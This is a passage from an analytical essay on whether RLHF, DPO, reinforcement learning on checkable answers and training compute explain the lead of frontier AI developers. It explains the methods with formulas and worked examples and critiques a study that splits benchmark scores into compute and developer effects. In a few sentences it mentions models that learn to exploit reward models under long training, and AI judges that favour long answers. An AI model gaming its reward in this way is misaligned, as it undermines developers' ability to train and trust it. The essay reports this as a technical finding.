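| Coding | LiveCodeBench v6, programming problems | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Following instructions | IFBench, exact instructions | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Web search | BrowseComp, facts that are hard to find | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

RLHF improved the two Arena-Hard scores by 6.0 and 14.4 points. Scores on the other benchmarks that Chang and colleagues monitored during this stage, for mathematics and following exact instructions, changed by at most 1.3 points. The pattern was much the same for GPT-4 three years earlier. Arena-Hard uses a language model instead of people as the judge, but it is a reasonable substitute here because its scores correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings in RSI Arena.

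Chang and colleagues added the RLHF stage for two reasons. Earlier training had made the model's answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful, and none of it had checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. They put RLHF last to keep the model's exposure to its reward as short as possible, because that reward is the easiest to exploit. The choice of prompts also mattered, since one unfiltered set made the model worse at coding and following instructions, and another hurt its scientific reasoning.

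*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that RLHF often weakens abilities the model already had, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tested several kinds of preference training on ten general language tasks and found that all of them could reduce performance somewhat, though a careful method kept the loss very small.

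*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) still describes preference training as a central way to shape how language models behave. This is compatible with small benchmark gains, since a model trained without it might score nearly as well but appeal to fewer people. However, none of these recent experiments trained a frontier model, and preference training may do more or less for a larger model.

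### Cheaper substitutes for human feedback

Even when people vote on which model is better, RLHF could give a developer a lasting lead only if rivals found it hard to do, and two published methods have made it easier.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ and solves it for the reward:

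$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives a loss that a developer can compute directly from pairs of answers:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

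At the start of training both ratios are 1, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other lowers the loss to 0.63. The developer needs only the pairs, the starting model and ordinary training software. In the 2023 paper, the method performed as well as or better than existing RLHF methods, including PPO, with almost no adjustment of settings.

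**AI feedback.** DPO still needs someone to choose between answers, but a language model can do that too. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), people supplied the helpfulness labels, while a model chose the less harmful of two answers. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), early studies suggest that AI feedback does about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and it costs much less.

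*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as consistent but more biased. Different people's random mistakes tend to cancel out, but if an AI judge always favours long answers, the model it trains will learn to write them.

These methods let a team do preference training without collecting its own human judgements. Chang and colleagues used a publicly downloadable reward model and prompts from a public collection. In RSI Arena, GPT-6 Astra trained a model that scored 1,095 in human ratings adjusted for length and formatting, against 1,094 for NVIDIA's own version. NVIDIA's version scored higher without the adjustment, and in a later round it won 39 of 65 direct contests, while Astra's model won 18. Public methods and data brought Astra close to a professional developer's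 result, at least for a small model.

Lambert objected early on that doing RLHF well, as opposed to just doing it, took a team of about five or more people with strong engineering skills. He thought better data and evaluation would help more than new methods, and he regarded DPO as a starting point for open developers rather than a solution. Developers also have unequal access to people's votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chatbot Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones, which gave the closed models' developers more data to learn from. A company with many users of its own can collect still more, and a rival can't get those users' judgements from a paper, as it can the procedure.

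## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers fit the claim better?

RLHF can make people prefer a model's answers, but it added almost nothing to GPT-4's exam scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the answer, is a more promising explanation for a capability gap. DeepSeek used it to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

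### A reward from a rule

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the rewards for R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first training on worked examples. The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so a program could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against a set of tests. R1-Zero also earned a reward for marking where its reasoning began and ended, which DeepSeek weighted equally with the reward for correct answers.

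These checks don't assess the reasoning. A solution can earn the full reward for accuracy because two mistakes cancel out, and a careful derivation earns none if it has a slip in the last line. But a rule has fewer weaknesses to exploit than a reward model, so a developer can train on it for longer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps. The last stage of R1's training also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that the model could learn to exploit them with longer training.

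RLVR works only where someone can write a reliable check, which DeepSeek considers difficult for tasks such as writing. A reliable check can also be too slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because checking the answers took so long, and R1 was not much better at those tasks than the company's earlier V3 model.

### How GRPO learns from right and wrong answers

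DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, normally needs a second network to predict how much reward the model can expect, and this network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it by comparing several attempts at the same question:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts at one question.
2. The checker gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
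3. The program works out each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.43 = 1.73$, and each wrong one has $(0-0.25)/0.43 = -0.58$. Other results give other advantages:

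| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure gets a strong push. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. (The standard deviation is also zero in that case, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

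This makes the starting model very important. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success, but at 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups will. This arithmetic leads directly to Beren's view that a developer first needs enough worked examples for the model to succeed occasionally.

The fourth step also limits how far each update can go. GRPO maximises

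$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta D$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the model gains nothing more from a correct attempt once that attempt has become 1.2 times as likely, or from a wrong one once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times what it was. The last term penalises the distance $D$ from a reference model, much as in RLHF. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from its starting point.

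GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not that token helped reach the answer. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's introduction to its interview with Jang, training then has to identify which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, a problem that AlphaGo's tree search avoided. GRPO compensates for this crude signal by using a very large number of attempts.

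### What DeepSeek gained

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. At each training step, it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem, and to 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers was used. Its answers became much longer. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

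This gain of 62 points is far larger than the 0.3 points that RLHF added to GPT-4's exam average. But the two figures come from different tests, and part of R1-Zero's gain may have come from a raw text predictor learning to finish its answers and put them in the right place. R1 allows a better comparison, because DeepSeek measured it before and after each of two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage mainly trained reasoning, and the second mixed reasoning problems with general requests and added the preference rewards.

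| Benchmark | Reasoning stage | Final mixed stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 66.1 → 70.7 | 71.2 → 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 57.5 → 63.5 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
| ArenaHard, judged by a language model | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by a language model | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |

The reasoning stage improved R1's mathematics, science and programming but had little effect on how often a judge preferred its answers, while the final stage did roughly the opposite. But R1's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose more in the final stage (283 points) than in the reasoning stage (153 points), perhaps because the final stage still included programming problems with automatic checks.

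### How much more does further training add?

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI made much of its progress by increasing pretraining about a million-fold, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 increased it another tenfold, but OpenAI soon retired that model, and developers turned to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. OpenAI has not disclosed this, but if it is true, post-training explains the whole 65-point difference between GPT-4o and o1 on the AIME.

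Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied what happens when a developer keeps adding computing power to this stage. They spent more than 400,000 GPU hours on training runs, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters, and measured how often it solved 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

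$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $R_C$ is the rate after training with an amount $C$ of computing power, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts out solving 25% of the problems, has a ceiling of 61%, and $B$ is 2. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ it solves 43%. Doubling the computing power from there raises this to 54%, a second doubling to 59%, and a third to 60%. A developer who sees only the first part of the curve could easily overestimate the later gains.

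Khatri and colleagues combined the best published methods into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted its curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of one run and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found such forecasts less dependable, reporting in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the accuracy of the forecasts varies with the training problems and the field of the test.

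Different recipes had different ceilings, which is the most important result for the claim about known techniques. In one comparison, a change in numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Developers use one program to write the attempts and another to train the model, and small rounding differences between them distort the ratio $\rho_i$. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely mostly removes the problem. A competitor that knew all about GRPO but missed this detail could not have made up the nine points with more computing power, because its curve would have levelled off at 52%. The precision fix mattered much less for the 8-billion-parameter model once Khatri and colleagues had added their other improvements, although it still helped a larger one.

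The ceiling also depends on the pretrained model. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result using a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning. Part of an apparent lead in RLVR may therefore come from better pretraining.

Long training also has diminishing returns. Wu and colleagues, who tried to improve RLVR with tree search, noted that several studies had found plateaus after thousands of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that a developer must increase reinforcement learning about 10,000-fold to match the benefit of letting a model use 100 times as much computing power on its answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replied that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Ord's ratio is best treated as a rough estimate,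 but like Khatri and colleagues' curves, it implies that each further gain takes much more training than the last.

### How much computing power do developers spend on it?

Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75% of the computing power used for pretraining. DeepSeek said its post-training budget for a later model was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

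The highest reported share comes from Cursor, which makes programming tools. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that its model Composer 1.5 took more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Digital Applied concludes that the same is now true at frontier laboratories generally, but one specialised programming model is poor evidence for that. Any developer that ran reinforcement learning for a long time on a modest pretrained model would also have a high ratio.

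The percentages are hard to compare because reinforcement learning includes several kinds of work. A developer can use the same amount of compute for a larger model, more attempts per question, more updates or a more compute-intensive checker. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends that researchers publish the total and how they divided it. The published figures for o3 and Grok 4 are only multiples of the compute used for earlier models, so we can't tell how OpenAI's total compares with xAI's.

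Researchers also disagree about how much of the training budget should go to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a joint formula for pretraining and reinforcement learning and found that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives pretraining the largest share, and in its model the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls. If the share keeps rising at the frontier, reinforcement learning will increasingly favour the companies with the most chips, as Amodei predicted.

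### New ability or better odds?

RLVR clearly raises the chance that a model's first answer is right. Researchers disagree about whether it also teaches the model to solve problems that were previously beyond it. The usual test is pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success is

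$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time usually fails on its first attempt, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. A benchmark that allows only one attempt would make the problem look too hard for the model, even though the model can already solve it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its RLVR-trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RLVR raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of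 them that the model solved within 256 attempts.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The untrained model solves each problem 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first to 90% but teaches it a habit that never works on the second.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 96% |
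| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as good on the first try, but it can now solve only half of the problems.

To check whether the untrained models had merely guessed the right numbers, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the untrained model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The results were similar for programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. The researchers also found that the untrained model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions itself, but they checked this on only two competition problems.

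Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They left open whether much longer training would change this. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, performed nearly the same in their tests, which seems to contradict Khatri and colleagues' finding that different methods have different performance ceilings. Scale probably explains the difference, since Khatri and colleagues showed that a method can look better in a short run but end up worse in a long one.

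The main counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues. As Khatri and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. They used several methods to keep training stable and the model's answers varied, and reported solution strategies that the original model did not have.

Newer work suggests that a model can gain and lose abilities in the same training run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the model had initially failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell and hid the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the stricter view that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve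 or destroy what the original model already contains.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model has no chance. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Training that raises its success rate to 5% makes the problem look newly solvable, even though the model could already solve it occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable order of training problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This is plausible even if RLVR only reinforces successes, because practice on easier problems can turn a near-zero chance on a harder one into an occasional success, which GRPO can then reinforce.

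Cheng and colleagues found both patterns when they trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics tests, single-attempt accuracy rose while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell. On BoxNet, a task that the original models rarely solved, the larger model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

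Cheng and colleagues also compared how the larger model solved 240 questions before and after training. The average number of approaches it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to that question. In one programming problem, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later answers used a faster binary search. This suggests that training may have added new approaches, but 16 answers are a small sample. An approach that the original model uses in 2% of its answers has about a 72% chance of not appearing in any of the 16. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that training can increase the number of solved problems just by making rare approaches more common.

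The evidence so far suggests that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, though it can add something close to a new ability when the model very rarely succeeded at first or training lasted long enough. None of these studies tested a frontier model, and the largest runs at OpenAI or Anthropic may behave differently.

It hardly matters which side is right for explaining a gap in benchmark scores, because RLVR can put one developer far ahead of another on most tests without creating any new ability. Someone who asks a model to solve a problem usually wants one answer. One success in sixty-four attempts is of little use unless something can identify the correct one, and if the user had a perfect checker, the models would often differ only in how much they cost to run. The dispute matters more for a rival that wants to catch up. If RLVR depends on what pretraining has already made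 possible, a company with a weaker pretrained model can't close the gap by copying the leader's reinforcement learning.

### Is this still "feedback training"?

A defender of the original claim could replace "RLHF" with "feedback training" and count RLVR as part of it. The claim then does much better on the first two parts of the test. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Amodei described companies scaling up such training in 2024. The gains of tens of points in mathematics are easily large enough to explain a lead in that field, though they would not explain one in creative writing, where developers cannot reliably check the output.

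The third part, whether rivals lack the technique or use it less well, remains open. Rivals have the basic method. R1 matched o1 on the AIME within months of o1's announcement, and Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with recipes published by DeepSeek, MiniMax and others. A leader might still have better practice problems, more computing power for this stage or a recipe with a higher performance ceiling. Khatri and colleagues show that such details can matter, but nobody has published a comparison of Anthropic's and Google's recipes that would show whether such details explain the present gap.

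The wider definition is fair when someone discussing reasoning models uses "feedback" loosely to mean any training in which the model writes an answer and learns from a score. RLHF and RLVR both work this way, and developers can use the same algorithms for both. R1's final training stage combined the two kinds of reward.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) can't stand in for RLHF when the argument relies on facts that are true only of RLHF. LeCun's remark that ChatGPT used familiar techniques was about a chatbot from 2022, so we can't infer from it how soon a rival can match a model trained two or four years later on millions of checked attempts. The two methods also need different resources. A company behind in RLHF can buy human judgements or use another model's, while one behind in RLVR may need a stronger pretrained model and enough chips to run the training at scale.

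## How much of the gap is compute, and how much is technique?

A company that trails in reinforcement learning may not know the leader's method, or may know it but lack the chips to run it at the same scale. Benchmark scores look the same in both cases. Mertens and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to tell the two apart. Their equation splits a model's score into contributions from training compute, progress that all developers share, the developer's lasting efficiency, and factors specific to that model.

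### The scores of 809 models

Mertens and colleagues gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test. They calculated training compute as six operations per parameter for each training token. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. They sorted the models into three release periods and estimated a separate effect for each of ten major developers, relative to small developers.

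Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789. With that increase, a model that answered 50% of questions correctly would answer 69% correctly.

The factors overlap, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. In these data, all of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's models belong to the larger half of the major developers' models, so a high score for an OpenAI model could reflect the company's skill or its computing power. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Suppose that compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, the developer's identity alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 50%. If compute is added first, it is credited with 40% and the developer with the remaining 10%. If the developer is added first, it is credited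 with 30% and compute with 20%. The averages are 30% for compute and 20% for the developer.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation and the developer's identity explained 14%. Shared progress explained little, and 47% was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation, and 36% was unexplained.

### From an effect to an amount of compute

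To make the effects easier to grasp, Mertens and colleagues converted them into compute factors. A developer's factor $M$ is how many times more compute a small developer would need for the same score. Multiplying compute by $M$ adds $\beta_c \log_{10} M$ to the log-odds, so setting this equal to the developer's effect $\nu_j$ gives

$$M = 10^{\nu_j/\beta_c}$$

Microsoft's effect of 1.407 is equivalent to a compute factor of about 61, because 1.407 divided by 0.789 is 1.783, and $10^{1.783}$ is about 61. DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives a factor of only 2.3. The same formula applies to shared progress. The effect between the first and last periods is 0.692, so a developer in late 2024 needed 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score than one in early 2023.

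Models from the same developer also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After accounting for compute, developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. This gap is nearly as large as Microsoft's advantage over small developers. A company with excellent methods can therefore still release a disappointing model, and one efficient model is weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

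The developer effect, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", includes good data, careful engineering and the use of a larger model as a teacher, as well as secret algorithms. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs looks very efficient because the formula leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

Efficiency mattered most for small models, and a company can be very good at making those efficient without having a model near the frontier. The smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro needed about 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Meta made similar progress in November 2026. Its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) claims that Muse Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the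 cost per task, although Meta estimated Muse Ember's costs itself.

### Progress at the top and the gap between rivals

The best-known result of the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary of the research, attributes this share to "scale alone". The figure does not measure how much of the leader's advantage over its rivals comes from compute.

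They took the highest-scoring models from the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and worked out how much each part of the equation contributed to their scores. Compute accounted for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's. They also divided up the improvement between the two, from 30.2% to 84.6%:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
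| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

On their figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, a difference of 3.7 powers of ten. Multiplying, $3.7 \times 0.789 = 2.9$, which is more than the whole improvement. The −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 used its compute less well by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's.

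This is good evidence that compute drove progress between 2023 and early 2025, but it doesn't explain why one company was ahead of another in 2025. If two rivals had both increased their compute 5,000-fold, the increase would explain nearly all of their progress but none of the gap between them.

The Shapley figures come closer to answering the question because they compare many models, including some from the same period. Compute's share is only 45%, even among the major developers. But the 122 models include small ones not meant to compete at the frontier, so the 45% figure doesn't measure compute's share among the best models either.

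### One gap between two rivals

We can use the published numbers to compare GPT-4.5 directly with DeepSeek-V3. Both belong to the last period, so shared progress cancels. They scored 84.6% and 73.2%, a gap of 0.70 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues list $10^{27.6}$ operations for GPT-4.5 and $10^{25.8}$ for DeepSeek-V3, a 63-fold difference. At 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, compute alone should have put GPT-4.5 ahead by 1.42, about twice the actual gap.

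The result depends heavily on the figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues took the sizes of large closed models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which estimates them, and warned that these numbers are very uncertain. We can check the figure against OpenAI's spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of training runs with the formula

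$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. With Denain and Wu's peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and the cheapest values in their main ranges (35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour), $10^{27.6}$ operations would cost about $4.8 billion. They estimate that all of OpenAI's final training runs for the models it released around that time, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. Epoch AI worked out OpenAI's spending partly from press reports, so the $500 million is uncertain too. OpenAI may also have used its chips better than the formula assumes, but that is very unlikely to explain a roughly tenfold difference.

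The comparison looks very different if GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the listed compute:

| Part of GPT-4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3 | With the listed compute | With a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| Developer | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Peculiar to the models | −1.24 | −0.45 |
| Actual gap in log-odds | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the right-hand column, compute accounts for about the whole gap, and OpenAI's estimated efficiency roughly cancels GPT-4.5's shortfall. This calculation is only rough, because a lower compute figure would also change the slope and OpenAI's effect. Still, a tenfold error in the compute estimate for one closed model is enough to change the explanation for the gap.

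### How precise are the developer effects?

The effects for frontier companies are the least certain. The table converts some of these effects into compute factors. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals (plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) and don't account for any error in the slope.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 37 to 99 |
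| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

For the same score, OpenAI might have needed anywhere from five times as much compute as a small developer to 1/550 as much, so the data can't show whether it had any lasting advantage in efficiency. By the central estimates, OpenAI was only 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic. That comparison may be more reliable than the wide ranges suggest, because an error in the slope would shift both companies' estimates in the same direction. However, Mertens and colleagues did not publish an interval for it.

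Microsoft's factor of 61 is much more precise, but it is weak evidence about the frontier. In the full sample, Microsoft is about 6 times as efficient as OpenAI. The order reversed when Mertens and colleagues analysed only the larger half of the major developers' models. Converted in the same way, those results make OpenAI about 3 times as efficient as Microsoft. A technique that greatly improves small models may lose much of its advantage in larger ones.

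### Do the authors' checks answer these objections?

Mertens and colleagues anticipated several of these problems. They repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai, which made DeepSeek-V3 the top model in the last period. Compute was still the largest source of improvement, at 1.5 in log-odds. But the published figures for this check don't add up. The four parts sum to 1.2, the table gives a total of 2.5, and the two scores imply 1.8. It is plausible that compute contributed the most, but the exact shares are unreliable.

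Other shapes for the curve relating compute to scores, and finer divisions of time, gave similar results. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, compute's share of top performance was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. Models varied far more in efficiency on this test, with a 186-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

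None of these checks tests the slope at the frontier. Among the larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.467 instead of 0.789. With that slope, the 5,000-fold increase in compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 also used a tenth of the listed compute, the increase accounts for 1.3 points, or about half the improvement. That is probably too low, since corrected figures for the largest models would make the slope steeper. Compute was probably still the main cause of progress in this period, but 80–90% looks more precise than the data allow.

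The exclusion of reasoning models is a more serious limitation today. Mertens and colleagues left out ten, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they put the ten back in, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the most important factor. Their data also end in March 2025, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so the study captures little of the effect of the technique most likely to explain a lead.

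### How unequal is the computing power?

Compute can explain a gap only if rivals have different amounts of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The table lists these estimates with each company's best ECI score as of 1 September 2026.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Best ECI score |
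|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 155.2 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 156.2 |

The two columns are only loosely related. Anthropic had the best model with about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power, and xAI scored slightly higher than Meta with less. The totals include computing power used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's in 2025, so a company with fewer users could have had more left for research than its total suggests.

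The differences in compute are also small by the standards of the MIT study. OpenAI had 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If the same ratio held for their training runs, the full-sample slope would predict an increase from 50% to about 53% on MMLU-Pro. An individual model's peculiarities could easily have a larger effect than that.

Among the top models, the lead can depend on the effort setting. In late November 2026, Zvi's blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort. One setting lower, it tied at 62 with its closest competitors, including OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of Anthropic's lead therefore came from compute that users pay for with each answer, which measures of training compute don't include.

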